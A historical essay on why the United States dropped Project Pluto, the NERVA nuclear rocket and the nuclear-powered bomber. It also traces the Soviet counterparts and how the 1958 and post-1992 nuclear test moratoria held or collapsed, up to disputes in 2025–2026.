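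The Pentagon preferred to spend about $20 million a year to preserve the technology. Defence Secretary Robert McNamara did not think the country needed new strategic weapons, because it already had intercontinental ballistic missiles and missile submarines that he considered safe from attack far into the future.

In June the House Appropriations Committee saw no point in further tests, because the full-power run had already shown that the reactor worked and no military system required it. The committee cut another $5.5 million and left $1 million for "mothballing" the project until the military had a use for it. On 1 July 1964 the AEC and the Air Force cancelled Pluto. It had cost $260 million and employed about 450 people at its peak.

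The House committee had in effect proposed pausing the work until the military needed the engine. People disagreed about whether it already did. Representative Melvin Price complained that the Pentagon had told Congress every year that it wanted a supersonic aircraft that could fly low. The magazine estimated that 100 of the missiles would cost under $1 billion and hit as hard as 60 missile submarines. So the missile still had a possible use when McNamara decided that the weapons he already had were good enough. His opinion counted for more than Price's because the Pentagon was the only possible buyer.

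Later accounts give more weight to the harm Pluto would have done. According to the Nevada National Security Site, some in the military worried that the missile would deafen, flatten and irradiate people along its route, including America's allies. Chapman University's *Project Pluto* also lists the risk to allies among the reasons for cancellation. There was also no acceptable place to test the missile. Planners quickly ruled out Nevada, then considered flying it in a figure of eight near Wake Island and dropping the hot reactor into the deep Pacific.

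These worries made the flight tests harder to approve. But in its June 1964 explanation, as the magazine quoted it, the House committee cited the missing requirement, not radiation or allies. The magazine also reported claims that the radioactive leakage would be spread too thinly to endanger anyone on the ground. Pluto is therefore poor evidence that the United States, for the sake of other people, gave up a weapon it wanted.

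### From missiles to Mars

The nuclear rocket programme, Rover, began at Los Alamos in 1955 and nearly lost its purpose within two years. The Air Force wanted a nuclear upper stage for its long-range missiles. By 1957 the Atlas missile was doing well with chemical engines, and on 2 October the AEC proposed cutting Rover's budget. Two days later the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The next year the United States created NASA, its civilian space agency, which took over the Air Force's part of Rover.

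Ballistic missiles took away the first purpose of both engines, but Rover found a new customer and Pluto did not.

In 1961 Aerojet and Westinghouse began turning the Los Alamos reactors into an engine called NERVA (Nuclear Engine for Rocket Vehicle Application). In 1962 the flow of hydrogen shook a reactor so hard that pieces of its fuel shot out. The engineers found the cause of the vibration and changed the design, and by 1964 they could run a reactor at full power, shut it down and start it again.

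| When | Reactor | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| September 1964 | NERVA A2 | 1,096 megawatts for 40 seconds |
| Late 1967 | NRX A6 | About 1,200 megawatts for an hour |
| June 1968 | Phoebus 2A | About 4,100 megawatts, the most powerful of the series |
| 1969 | XE | 28 starts and stops |

The figures for the last three come from University of Wisconsin lecture notes. The XE was the closest to a complete engine. Engineers fired it downwards into a low-pressure chamber that partly simulated conditions in space, and NASA judged the engine good enough for the Mars missions it was planning.

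Pluto and NERVA had shown that their reactors worked, but both still needed years of expensive development when they were cancelled. NASA had dropped a planned flight test in December 1963, and no NERVA engine ever flew. Hydrogen corroded the fuel in one long test, and heat cracked part of the reactor in another.

### A senator in place of a customer

NASA hoped to send people to Mars in 1981, but Congress had never agreed to pay for the mission. In February 1967 President Johnson approved a larger engine, NERVA II. According to *Atomic energy*, opponents in Congress killed it partly because they feared it would commit the country to a Mars expedition costing $200 billion.

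Work on the smaller engine continued for a few more years while its possible missions disappeared. The government closed the production line for the Saturn V, the rocket that would have lifted NERVA into orbit, and cancelled the last planned Moon landings. NASA was now counting on the space shuttle, which could have carried a small nuclear engine into orbit but did not need one itself.

NERVA lasted as long as it did largely because of Clinton Anderson, a senator from New Mexico, where Los Alamos is. He had secured Rover's money in 1957, and when the test buildings in Nevada fell behind schedule, he took charge of the construction. From 1963 he chaired the Senate's space committee. Johnson paid for NERVA II out of his contingency fund because he wanted Anderson's support for Medicare.

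Anderson could get Congress to fund NERVA, but he could not make the president spend the money. In 1971 the Nixon administration asked for $17.4 million for NERVA. Congress provided $69 million, but the administration spent only $29 million. The next year Congress provided $100 million for a smaller engine that would fit inside the shuttle, but Nixon cancelled it.

Anderson left the Senate on 3 January 1973, and NASA announced the termination two days later. He had been ill and less active for some time, so his departure may not have decided the timing. According to BuzzFeed News' *We Could Have Reached Pluto 29 Years Ago*, the head of NASA had promised him a smaller nuclear rocket, which the agency never built. Rover and NERVA had cost about $1.4 billion.

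The roles had been reversed with the supersonic airliner, which the president wanted but Congress refused to fund. In 1974 Congress passed a law making it harder for presidents to withhold money it had approved.

The two cases may also be connected. After Nixon tried to end NERVA in 1971, Anderson and another of its supporters, Margaret Chase Smith of Maine, reportedly retaliated by helping to defeat the airliner he backed. The airliner lost by 46 votes to 51, so their two votes alone could not have changed the result.

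### What happened when a purpose came back

Roughly speaking, people tried to restart the nuclear rocket whenever a new use appeared and gave up when that use disappeared. This pattern is evidence that loss of purpose stopped the project. Such evidence is needed because it is easy to claim afterwards that nobody needed a cancelled project.

The first new use was defence against Soviet missiles. In 1983 planners of the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's missile defence programme, identified jobs that needed something more powerful than a chemical rocket. From 1987 to 1991 the government spent $139 million on a secret project called Timberwind. Its reactor would have passed hydrogen through a bed of small fuel particles and, in theory, outperformed NERVA. The work moved to another programme in 1991 and ended a few years later. The Soviet Union had collapsed by then, which probably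 weakened the case for it.

President George H. W. Bush revived the original purpose of nuclear rockets in 1989, when he proposed sending people to Mars. Gerry Farbman of Westinghouse offered NASA the NERVA technology again, and showed a workshop a 1966 advertisement announcing that Mars was closer. NASA then dropped Mars from its priorities, which again left nuclear rockets as what Atomic Insights' *U.S. Nuclear Rocket Programs* calls "a technology with no mission".

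The latest American attempt was DRACO, a project of NASA and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The military mainly wanted it for moving spacecraft quickly between the Earth and the Moon. Lockheed Martin was to build it for a first test in orbit by 2027, and the main phases would have cost $499 million. The government cancelled DRACO in 2025. DARPA explained that launches had become so much cheaper that an efficient engine was no longer worth developing. Cheap chemical rockets had become a substitute for DRACO, as ballistic missiles had for Pluto.

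Cost and technical difficulty also counted against each of these projects, but a strong enough purpose would have justified the cost. No taboo or treaty prevented work on the nuclear rocket from resuming, and officials were willing to pay for it again when they had a use for it.

The Soviet Union also worked on nuclear rockets, but American intelligence analysts mistook some of that work for weapons research. For years they suspected that one Soviet site was developing beam weapons, and such fears led the United States to spend heavily on its own beam-weapon research. Garthoff (2016), a historian of the Cold War, reports that inspectors visited the site in 1992 and found that it had been studying a nuclear rocket for a flight to Mars. If the analysts had guessed right, Rover's supporters could have pointed to a Soviet rival.

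### What survived and what had to be relearned

NASA laid off staff as soon as it ended NERVA, and the office that had run the programme closed within six months. Much of the knowledge survived on paper. *An historical perspective of the NERVA nuclear rocket engine technology program*, a history written for NASA in 1991, called it a "comprehensive and viable" base for new missions. That assessment may be optimistic, since the history was recommending the technology for Bush's Mars plan.

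Los Alamos National Laboratory gives a less cheerful account. The engineers worked so fast that they recorded many of their results only in informal progress reports. The government kept these reports secret until the programme ended, then declassified them all at once, and many were later destroyed. The practical knowledge of the people who had built and run the engines was even harder to preserve.

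Later engineers also faced different requirements. NERVA used highly enriched uranium, which can also be used in bombs. DRACO was to use a less enriched kind, so its designers could not copy an old reactor core. The 1960s tests released exhaust into the open air over Nevada, but a new programme would almost certainly have to capture it, which would require a different and more expensive test site.

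The gap probably set the technology back by years rather than decades. When NASA and DARPA chose Lockheed Martin in 2023, they expected to fly an engine in about four years. They were too optimistic, but even a programme three times as long would account for only a small part of the 50 years since NERVA. For most of that time, nobody was trying to relearn the technology, because nobody was funding the work.

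### Pluto's purpose returns in Russia

In March 2018 President Putin announced that Russia was developing the Burevestnik, a cruise missile powered by a small nuclear reactor. He presented it as a way round American missile defences. Air & Space Forces Magazine had made the same argument for Pluto in 1964, pointing out that a successful defence against ballistic missiles would not stop a missile flying close to the ground. McNamara did not need such a weapon because he expected ballistic missiles to keep getting through. Russia's leaders were less confident that theirs would, or at least wanted to appear less confident.

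In October 2025 Russia claimed that a Burevestnik had flown 14,000 kilometres in about 15 hours. The head of Norway's military intelligence service confirmed that Russia had launched one from Novaya Zemlya, an Arctic island group. His statement is good evidence of a test, but it does not establish how far the missile flew or whether the reactor powered it all the way. If the Russian figures are right, its average speed was about 930 kilometres an hour. Pluto would have flown four times as fast, so the Burevestnik would be much easier to shoot down once found.

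The American halt on Pluto has held for more than 60 years. Russia started its Burevestnik programme decades after the halt and for its own reasons, so the programme is not American work that moved abroad.

The United States has shown no public sign of reviving Pluto in reply. It still relies on ballistic missiles for the job Pluto was meant to do, and the military requirement that the House committee asked for in 1964 has never appeared.

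## How two rivals dropped the nuclear-powered aircraft without an agreement

Project Pluto's engine was for an uncrewed missile. A larger American programme, which began in 1946, tried to put a reactor in a crewed bomber, and the Soviet Union later tried the same. Both governments gave up in the 1960s without an agreement. When the Americans stopped in March 1961, their intelligence agencies still believed that the Soviets had a programme.

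### Unlimited range and a very heavy shield

A reactor could keep an aircraft in the air for days without refueling. In 1955 the US Air Force asked for a bomber that could take off from deep inside the United States, reach a target anywhere in the world by a roundabout route, and fly home. A later plan, called CAMAL, would have kept missile-armed aircraft in the air continuously. The Navy wanted nuclear seaplanes for long patrols.

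General Electric and Pratt & Whitney worked on rival engines. In General Electric's design, the reactor heated the air directly, as in Pluto. In Pratt & Whitney's, liquid metal carried heat from the reactor to a second loop of liquid metal, which heated the air inside a jet engine.

The main obstacle was radiation. Protecting the crew would take more than 100,000 pounds of shielding, and a larger reactor needs more shielding. General Electric's reactor had to be large because it needed a big surface to heat the air. Liquid metal carries heat much better than air, so Pratt & Whitney could use a smaller reactor and a lighter shield. But according to GAO, which audited the programme after it ended, nobody had yet used Pratt & Whitney's coolant in a reactor in November 1959, and the reactor's structural alloy was still under development.

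Engineers could save some weight by dividing the shield between the reactor and the crew compartment. That left the rest of the aircraft exposed to radiation, so they had to find out how well tyres, oils and electronic parts withstood it.

The reactor had to be very hot as well. General Electric expected about 26,000 pounds of thrust if air reached the turbine at 1,500 degrees Fahrenheit, and about 42,000 pounds at 1,700 degrees. The higher temperature required better fuel elements, which were not ready. At the lower temperature, the aircraft might have flown, but it would have had little thrust to spare for weapons or speed.

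A crash was another danger. In December 1957 a government committee advised against nuclear-powered flights over the continental United States if a crash could release significant radioactive material. It wanted a base on the coast or an island. The AEC later refused to let the Air Force use its Idaho test site for flights, after the government had spent about $780,000 designing a base there.

### What each side flew

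The Air Force flew a modified B-36 bomber, the NB-36H, 47 times between July 1955 and March 1957 with a three-megawatt reactor on board. The flights tested the shielding, and ordinary engines provided all the thrust.

Engineers got further on the ground. In January 1956, they ran a jet engine in Idaho entirely on heat from a reactor. In tests that ended in January 1961, they started two jet engines on nuclear heat alone. But as GAO's *Review of Manned Aircraft Nuclear Propulsion Program* (1963) notes, no American aircraft ever flew on nuclear power, and nobody built a prototype.

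Soviet designers had studied nuclear bombers since 1952 and had built a full-size mock-up, but the project had low priority until 1955. Garthoff, who worked for the CIA during the rivalry, thinks the NB-36H raised its priority. Soviet intelligence concluded that a flight in late December 1955 had successfully tested the shielding of an airborne reactor, and saw this as a step towards a nuclear bomber. According to GAO, though, the first experiments in the air took place only in February 1956. Soviet intelligence may have had the date wrong, or the Soviets may have reacted to a flight that proved very little.

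The Soviets put their own reactor in a Tu-95, their largest bomber, and nicknamed the plane the Swallow. After many delays, it flew with the reactor in the summer of 1961, again on ordinary engines. The flights succeeded as tests but soon showed that protecting the crew was too difficult.

### The supposed Soviet lead

American intelligence agencies gave their joint view of Soviet forces in secret national intelligence estimates. The agencies first mentioned nuclear-powered aircraft in an estimate from November 1957, a month after Sputnik. They had no positive evidence that the Soviets were researching such aircraft, but thought the Soviets were probably testing parts.

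The 1958 estimates were more alarming. In June the agencies raised the possibility of an early test flight, and in December they wrote that the Soviet Union could fly a testbed "within the next few years". The intelligence chiefs of the Navy and the Joint Staff thought in December that one might fly in 1959. Air Force intelligence added a footnote to both estimates saying that a Soviet prototype could already be flying.

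By Garthoff's count, the Air Force dissented from eight estimates, always because it expected Soviet success sooner than the other agencies did. In February 1960 it thought a few Soviet nuclear bombers might be in service by mid-1964. It reasoned that the Soviets would find such a bomber useful, had the necessary technology and had shown interest. These were good reasons to expect a programme, but not evidence of how far it had got. In the same document, the agencies admitted they had not identified any specific Soviet programme.

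Other Americans were more careful with the little evidence available. Early in 1958 General Electric studied a nuclear jet engine proposed in a Soviet book. Its engineers found the figures realistic but saw no sign that anyone was developing the engine.

On 1 December 1958 the trade journal Aviation Week announced that the Soviet Union was flight-testing a nuclear-powered bomber. It printed drawings and dimensions, and claimed that people had seen it flying near Moscow. According to Ingenium's *Fakes that pay off*, a history from the organisation that runs Canada's national science museums, the magazine also noted that Soviet publications on nuclear aircraft had multiplied, and that something similar had happened before Sputnik.

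The flight had not happened. The article contained some real secrets about an aircraft that American intelligence called the Bounder, but the Bounder was a conventional bomber and first flew almost eleven months later. Garthoff thinks someone invented most of the story to win support for the American programme. Nobody publicly identified the source of the leak. The magazine's editor later argued that whether the aircraft had flown on nuclear power was "not really the point", because the United States was falling behind anyway.

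President Eisenhower said angrily on 10 December that no intelligence supported the report. The next year the AEC chairman told Congress he knew of nobody in the government with dependable information about the Soviet programme. In November 1959 Vasily Yemelyanov, a senior Soviet nuclear official, visited Idaho and denied that his country had flown such an aircraft. Garthoff, his interpreter, asked him about it afterwards in private. Yemelyanov said that the Soviet Union did have a programme, but that the military ran it and he did not know how it was going.

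Garthoff thinks the public took only slight interest in the supposed gap. That may be true compared with the "missile gap", the supposed Soviet lead in ballistic missiles. But Ingenium reports that hundreds of American newspapers discussed the imaginary bomber, and that a toy company was selling a plastic model of it by April 1959.

The intelligence agencies were right that a Soviet programme existed, and their guess that it would have a testbed within a few years was reasonable. The Air Force was wrong about who was ahead, since the Swallow flew with its reactor about six years after the Americans began the same kind of test.

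### Eight years of trying to cancel it

American officials tried to end the programme long before they succeeded. In April 1953 the National Security Council, the president's main forum for defence and foreign policy, decided to eliminate it as unnecessary for national security, and the Defense Department cut off new money. But the Joint Chiefs of Staff had declared a military requirement for a nuclear aircraft engine in 1951, and nobody had withdrawn it. The work continued on a smaller scale with money left over from earlier years. In November 1954 the Air Force and the AEC told General Electric that the need was urgent, and the programme grew again.

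In December 1956, after a meeting with Eisenhower, officials cancelled the supersonic bomber that the engines were meant for, but work on the engines continued. By then, engineers expected the bomber to be heavier than planned and to cover less distance at supersonic speed.

In October 1957 members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which also backed Pluto, cited the newly launched Sputnik in an appeal to Eisenhower on the programme's behalf. The Air Force asked to put a nuclear engine in an existing type of aircraft so that it could fly sooner. Eisenhower refused in February 1958 because he thought rushing to fly would divert effort from building a useful military aircraft.

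According to Garthoff, the National Security Council also decided in 1958 to cancel the programme, but the Air Force, the AEC and the Joint Committee blocked the decision. GAO's detailed history lists no such decision that year. Garthoff draws partly on a memoir by Eisenhower's science adviser, so GAO may have missed a decision that the White House kept quiet. But he is wrong to call this the first attempt, because GAO records an earlier decision to cancel, in April 1953, which the programme's supporters outlasted.

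The 1959 cutback did more damage. That July, Herbert York, the Pentagon's director of research, ended preparations for an early flight. He thought the engineers were at least four years from testing an engine that could "just barely fly", and that no useful aircraft was possible before about 1970. He also thought earlier managers had spent too much on short cuts to a first flight and too little on a better reactor. The Air Force kept making its case. Air University Quarterly Review's *Air Force Nuclear Propulsion* (1959), a special issue that autumn and winter, opened with an article by the Air Force chief of staff.

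In his last budget, Eisenhower halved the programme's funding and left enough for only one of the two engines, without choosing which. President Kennedy cancelled both on 28 March 1961. He told Congress that after nearly 15 years the chance of a militarily useful aircraft in the foreseeable future was "still very remote". He also expected a first experimental flight to cost at least another $1 billion. At the time, contractors employed more than 7,000 people on the programme.

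GAO put the total cost up to 30 June 1961 at $1,040 million, unadjusted for inflation. The Air Force paid about $518 million, the AEC $508 million and the Navy $14 million. About $17 million of the total went on little-used facilities, including $8 million for an engine-testing site in Idaho used only for storage.

Garthoff gives a cost of about $7 billion but doesn't say which year's dollars he is using. They are probably 1996 dollars, because he took the figure from a book that he also uses for other nuclear projects, and he gives those costs in 1996 dollars. Inflation would then explain most of the difference from GAO's total.

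The Soviets ran their programme separately and got stuck on the same shielding problem as the Americans, which suggests that bad management was not the main reason for giving up. Steadier management would have wasted less money, since the American programme went through eight sets of objectives in nine years. Aviation Week (1963) argued that constant reviews and changes of direction had doomed it. GAO thought that such a large programme needed stable aims to be efficient, but did not judge whether the changes had been justified.

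In June 1959 the AEC's own advisers thought that General Electric could build engines good enough for military aircraft and wanted to see them fly. York and Kennedy cancelled the programme because they expected the first aircraft to be expensive and not very good, a judgment that didn't depend on nuclear flight being impossible.

### Did the estimates follow doubts at home?

Garthoff argues that American estimates of the Soviet programme followed doubts about the American programme more closely than what was known about the Soviet one. The dates allow a rough test of this claim.

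| Date of estimate | State of the American programme | What the agencies thought of the Soviet programme |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November 1957 | Supporters were pressing for an early flight | Probably testing parts, but no positive evidence |
| December 1958 | Eisenhower had refused to rush a flight | Could fly a testbed within a few years |
| February 1960 | The Pentagon had given up early flight | Probably existed, but unlikely to put bombers in service by mid-1964 |
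| June 1961 | Kennedy had cancelled it | Could have flown a testbed in 1960, but no evidence that one existed |
| August 1961 | Cancelled | Perhaps in serious difficulty, and unlikely to produce a useful aircraft by 1966 |
| July 1963 | Cancelled | Delayed, and perhaps cut back or cancelled |

On the whole, the dates support him. The agencies became more doubtful after the 1959 cutback and more doubtful still after the cancellation, and they did not mention Soviet nuclear aircraft in the relevant 1962 estimates. The Air Force had stopped dissenting by June 1961, ten weeks after Kennedy's decision. Its new intelligence chief, who never dissented on the subject, took over in July, so the change of personnel came too late to explain why the dissents stopped.

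The best evidence for Garthoff's view is that the Soviets were making progress when the Americans lost interest. The Swallow flew with its reactor in the same summer that the agencies concluded the Soviet programme might be in serious trouble. The programme was in trouble, as they suspected, but they did not know about the flights.

The same pattern could have a more innocent explanation. Soviet writers published little about nuclear aircraft after 1959, and in August 1961 the agencies cited the drop in Soviet statements as one reason for doubt. American engineers had also failed to make a light enough shield after 15 years, so it was reasonable to expect that Soviet engineers were struggling too.

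A later dissent also fits Garthoff's argument badly. In October 1963 the Air Force objected to an estimate because it left out nuclear aircraft, and suggested that a Soviet nuclear bomber might appear in about 1968. By then there was no American programme to protect, though some officers may have hoped to revive one.

The estimates followed the American programme, but this does not prove that analysts shaped them to protect it. Garthoff says there was reluctance before the cancellation to weaken the argument from Soviet competition, and his account carries some weight because he worked for the CIA at the time. The case that estimates were shaped is strongest for the Air Force, which wanted the aircraft and gave the most alarming warnings.

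### When the Soviet Union stopped

Garthoff dates the Soviet cancellation to 1961, after the Swallow's flights. His main source for the Soviet side is a 1993 article by Mikhail Rebrov, a retired colonel, in the Russian military newspaper *Krasnaya zvezda*. Other accounts describe later flights and a follow-on design that the Soviets did not cancel until the later 1960s.

Rebrov used authorised interviews and declassified records, so his account deserves some weight. But the people he interviewed may have misremembered dates after 30 years, and the authorities may have chosen what he could see. The accounts may also describe different things, since giving up on a bomber in 1961 would not necessarily have ended every test or design study. We can be fairly confident that the Soviets had lost interest in a nuclear bomber by the end of 1961, but much less confident that all the work had stopped.

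If the later date is right, the Soviets continued for years after Kennedy publicly cancelled the American programme. Even by Garthoff's dates, they flew the Swallow a few months after Kennedy's message to Congress. The American halt therefore did not make them stop at once, and Garthoff thinks they stopped because they ran into the same difficulties and doubts as the Americans.

In November 1961 the Soviet defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, and the head of military intelligence, Pyotr Ivashutin, proposed spreading a false story that their country had flown a nuclear-powered aircraft. They wanted to claim that designers had based a bomber of unlimited range on the M-50, which Americans called the Bounder. Aviation Week had printed much the same story three years earlier. Garthoff thinks that article and the Bounder's appearance at an air show in July 1961 may have helped suggest the idea.

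There is no sign that anyone carried out the plan. It was presumably meant to make the Americans waste money, but it would have come too late to keep their programme going. Garthoff doubts that either government would have tried such a trick without first ruling out that the other might build the aircraft. If he is right, the proposal is some evidence that Soviet military leaders had given up on building a real nuclear-powered aircraft by November 1961, though governments also exaggerate weapons they are still trying to build.

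### Why neither side went back

By 1961 both countries had ballistic missiles that could do the nuclear-powered bomber's main job. A missile could reach a distant target in about half an hour, needed no crew, and was very hard to stop. The success of American missiles influenced Kennedy's decision. In the Soviet Union, Nikita Khrushchev had set up a separate missile force in December 1959 and reduced the role of bombers.

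The missiles also explain why neither side needed a promise from the other. A few secret Soviet nuclear-powered bombers would have added little to the threat the United States already faced from missiles, and the same was true in reverse. The two governments could therefore stop without inspecting each other. They went on competing with missiles, which worked better, so they had not become more restrained.

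But missiles can't hunt submarines or watch for an approaching attack, and York's office had listed both as possible jobs for a nuclear aircraft. The Navy still had some interest in using one for such work after 1961, and it paid Lockheed to develop ideas for converting the C-5A, a huge transport aircraft, to nuclear power. Conventional aircraft could do that work, though, by refuelling or taking turns, and a nuclear aircraft would still have needed a heavy shield.

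The AEC also continued some of the research. In the year after the cancellation, it had almost $20 million for high-temperature materials and reactors, and it kept some of the staff and equipment. A later government could have revived the project without starting from nothing, but none had a strong enough reason to pay for the aircraft.

Most of the shielding problem goes away when an aircraft has no crew, as Pluto's designers had found. *Russia's nuclear-powered 'Skyfall' missile is dirty and dangerous* (Brumfiel and Jin, 2026) describes two MIT researchers' analysis of the Burevestnik, the cruise missile that Russia tested in October 2025. If the researchers are right about how it worked, that test was the first flight of any nuclear-powered aircraft. Sixty-five years after Kennedy cancelled the American programme, no crewed aircraft is known to have flown on nuclear power.

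## Halts that depended on a rival's word

The United States and the Soviet Union could each drop the nuclear-powered aircraft without checking on the other. Nuclear test explosions mattered more because a country that continued them could improve its warheads while its rival held back, so each government wanted proof that the other had stopped. Both stopped in 1958 and again in the early 1990s. The first halt collapsed after less than three years. The second has lasted more than three decades, although it also has no treaty in force.

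With biological weapons, the United States stopped and stayed stopped even though the Soviet Union cheated on a large scale.

### Stopping without a treaty

In the summer of 1958 Western and Soviet scientists met in Geneva to work out how to detect nuclear tests. President Eisenhower then announced that the United States was ready to negotiate a ban and would suspend its tests after finishing that autumn's series. The American suspension began on 31 October, and the Soviet Union stopped testing a few days later. Britain also suspended its tests.

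The governments could not agree on a treaty, partly because they were divided over whether to settle inspections before stopping tests. Menzies, Australia's prime minister, told his parliament in *Nuclear Test* (1961) that the Western powers had proposed in July 1957 that experts design an inspection system, and that the Soviet Union did not respond. Time's *The Atom* reported that the Soviet Union wanted tests to stop immediately and permanently, with talks about inspection later. Once tests had stopped for good, the Americans would have had little left to offer in exchange for inspections. But if inspections came first, Soviet leaders would have had to open a closed country to foreigners before getting anything in return.

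John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, suggested that the Soviet Union also thought it was behind. He said some Western experts believed the Geneva talks had shown Soviet scientists how much more the Americans knew about nuclear weapons. The side that is behind has more to gain from further tests, so the Soviet Union was more likely than the United States to want to resume them.

The American suspension was meant to last a year. In August 1959 the United States extended it to the end of December, and Britain did the same. The Soviet Union then announced that it would not test unless another country tested first. Time pointed out that the Americans now had to let the suspension continue or take the blame for ending it. When the extension ran out, Eisenhower declared the country free to test again but promised to give notice first. After that, no government was committed to suspending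 tests until a set date, and fear of blame was much of what kept them from testing.

### The problem underground

A nuclear explosion in the air leaves radioactive debris that drifts across borders, where other countries can collect it. An underground explosion may produce only a tremor, and a small tremor can look like an earthquake. A country can also muffle the explosion by setting off the bomb in a large cavity instead of packing it tightly into rock. Much less of the shock then reaches the rock, and distant instruments record a weaker signal. Specialists call this decoupling, and American physicists raised the possibility during the Geneva talks.

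Inspectors had to visit the source of a suspicious tremor to be sure whether it was a nuclear test. The Soviet Union insisted on a veto over any inspection, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, an official guide to American diplomatic records. A government that had just tested in secret would have used its veto to block the inspection that could expose it.

In June 1961 the American ambassador in Moscow suggested going back to a smaller proposal, a ban on tests in the atmosphere and under the sea. Such a ban would have avoided the argument about inspections, since outsiders could check it from their own territory. But it would have left both countries free to test underground.

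### Two days' notice

While the talks dragged on, both countries kept the ability to test. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes pressure on Eisenhower and then Kennedy to end the moratorium so that the United States could test small battlefield weapons. American officials also worried that the Soviets had already resumed testing in secret.

The Soviet Union announced on 30 August 1961 that it was resuming nuclear tests. It began on 1 September and had carried out three by 5 September. On 30 October it exploded a bomb that the Americans estimated at fifty megatons. A test series like that takes more than two days to organise, so Soviet engineers must have been preparing it while their diplomats were still negotiating.

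American intelligence learned of the announcement beforehand, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, and the White House published a reply about two hours after the broadcast. Kennedy ordered underground tests on 5 September, and the first took place ten days later. That was also very fast, which suggests the Nevada test site had never been far from ready.

Both sides could therefore restart easily. The halt lasted nearly three years because neither government wanted to be the first to resume testing, and it ended soon after one of them decided that testing was worth the blame. The Berlin Wall had gone up in August 1961, and relations were already very bad.

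American officials did not want to repeat the experience. In early October Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, wrote to oppose another "uncontrolled" moratorium, according to the Office of the Historian's *October 1961*. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. They had agreed to ban the tests they could detect from outside, and they kept testing underground for almost three more decades.

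### A law with an exit clause

The second time, the Soviet Union stopped first. It held its last nuclear test in October 1990, and Mikhail Gorbachev announced a moratorium a year later. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, had hoped for a joint halt, partly because Russia could hardly afford tests. President George H. W. Bush's administration refused, and carried out an underground test within days of a June summit with Yeltsin.

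Congress overruled the administration. On 4 June 1992 the House voted 237 to 167 for a one-year moratorium on nuclear tests that would end if a former Soviet republic tested, according to the League of Conservation Voters. Senators Mark Hatfield, James Exon and George Mitchell then attached their own version to an appropriations bill. Under the text in the Congressional Record, the government could spend money on a test only if the amendment permitted that test. Bush signed the bill, which was hard for him to veto because it also funded the Superconducting Super Collider in his home state.

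The amendment stopped all tests for nine months and then allowed up to 15 over the next three and a quarter years, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *Nuclear Testing Ban*. The United States carried out none of them. After 30 September 1996 the law banned underground tests altogether, "unless a foreign state conducts a nuclear test after this date". India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in 1998, which lifted the ban.

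For 28 years, the American halt has depended on presidents choosing to continue it. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996 and bans all nuclear explosions, would have made the halt binding. President Clinton signed it, but the Senate rejected it in 1999 by 51 votes to 48. The treaty can take effect only when 44 named countries have ratified it, and nine of them have not, including the United States and China. Russia withdrew its ratification in November 2023.

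Other countries mostly stopped too. China and France kept testing until 1996, but North Korea is the only country definitely known to have tested since 1998, and its last test was in 2017. AP's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026) reports over 2,000 tests before the treaty opened for signature and fewer than a dozen since.

### What the weapons laboratories got instead

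In 1961 an American president could be sure that a warhead worked only by testing it. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025) describes the substitute that the laboratories have had since 1993, a programme that uses computer simulations and laboratory experiments to check that old warheads still work. It includes subcritical experiments, which use nuclear material but stop short of a self-sustaining chain reaction. The United States had carried out 34 of these by May 2024. For 2026 the government requested $4.2 billion for the part of its weapons budget that includes this research, $1.1 billion more than the year before.

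The programme has probably done a lot to keep the testing halt in place. Unlike Boeing's airliner team, nuclear weapons designers kept their jobs, and they received some of the world's best computers, so they had less reason to campaign for new tests. They also had to report every year on whether the weapons were reliable, which gave presidents a reason not to test. In 2024 the head of the agency that runs the programme saw no technical reason to resume testing.

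Some weapons scientists disagree. An expert quoted by the Star Tribune said they believe the country will need tests to keep its arsenal reliable in the long run, whatever other countries do.

The halt also protects an American lead. The United States carried out 1,054 tests by its own count, far more than any other country except the Soviet Union. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, argues that new American tests would give Russia and China an excuse to test as well and catch up. Rusten (2026), in *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Testing*, thinks China would gain the most from a return to testing but is extremely unlikely to go first. If she is right, China now has more reason than its rivals to want further tests, roughly as Dulles thought the Soviet Union did.

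### Listening for explosions

Detection has improved greatly since the Geneva talks. The treaty's organisation is building a network of 337 stations and laboratories, of which 307 were certified by February 2026. They record tremors in the ground, sound waves in the sea, very low sounds in the air and radioactive particles. According to *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (Floyd, 2026), the network can detect explosions equal to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3 per cent of the Hiroshima bomb's yield. It detected all six North Korean tests.

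Countries have kept supporting the network even as they backed away from the treaty. Russia certified the last of its 32 stations in December 2023, a month after withdrawing its ratification, and still sends the data to Vienna, as Floyd told Chernenko in *«Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям»*.

But the organisation cannot inspect a suspicious site until the treaty takes effect. About 250 experts have practised such an inspection in Namibia, where the organisers had planted all the evidence.

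The treaty bans any explosion that involves a self-sustaining chain reaction, however small. The network cannot detect every banned explosion, and a country could carry out tests of a few tonnes with little risk of detection. Since 2019 the State Department has said that Russia has carried out such tests. Russia and China may also believe that the treaty allows some very small explosions, according to a National Academies study. If so, governments that say they have stopped testing may disagree about what counts as a test.

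### Testing "on an equal basis"

On 29 October 2025, US time, President Trump posted that he had ordered the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Russia had just announced tests of the Burevestnik cruise missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo, but those tests involved no nuclear explosion.

It was unclear what kind of tests Trump wanted. Defense Daily's *Trump* reported that his energy secretary said within days that the tests would not be nuclear explosions. But The Washington Times (2025) reported that when an interviewer asked Trump about underground detonations, he replied that the United States would test "like other countries do". President Putin told his military to develop options for resuming tests, and his spokesman said that Russia would follow if the United States went first.

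The dispute became more specific on 6 February 2026, the day after the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals expired. In *Statement by U.S. Under Secretary of State for Arms Control*, DiNanno (2026) accused China of conducting a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and using decoupling to hide it. China called the charge an outright lie.

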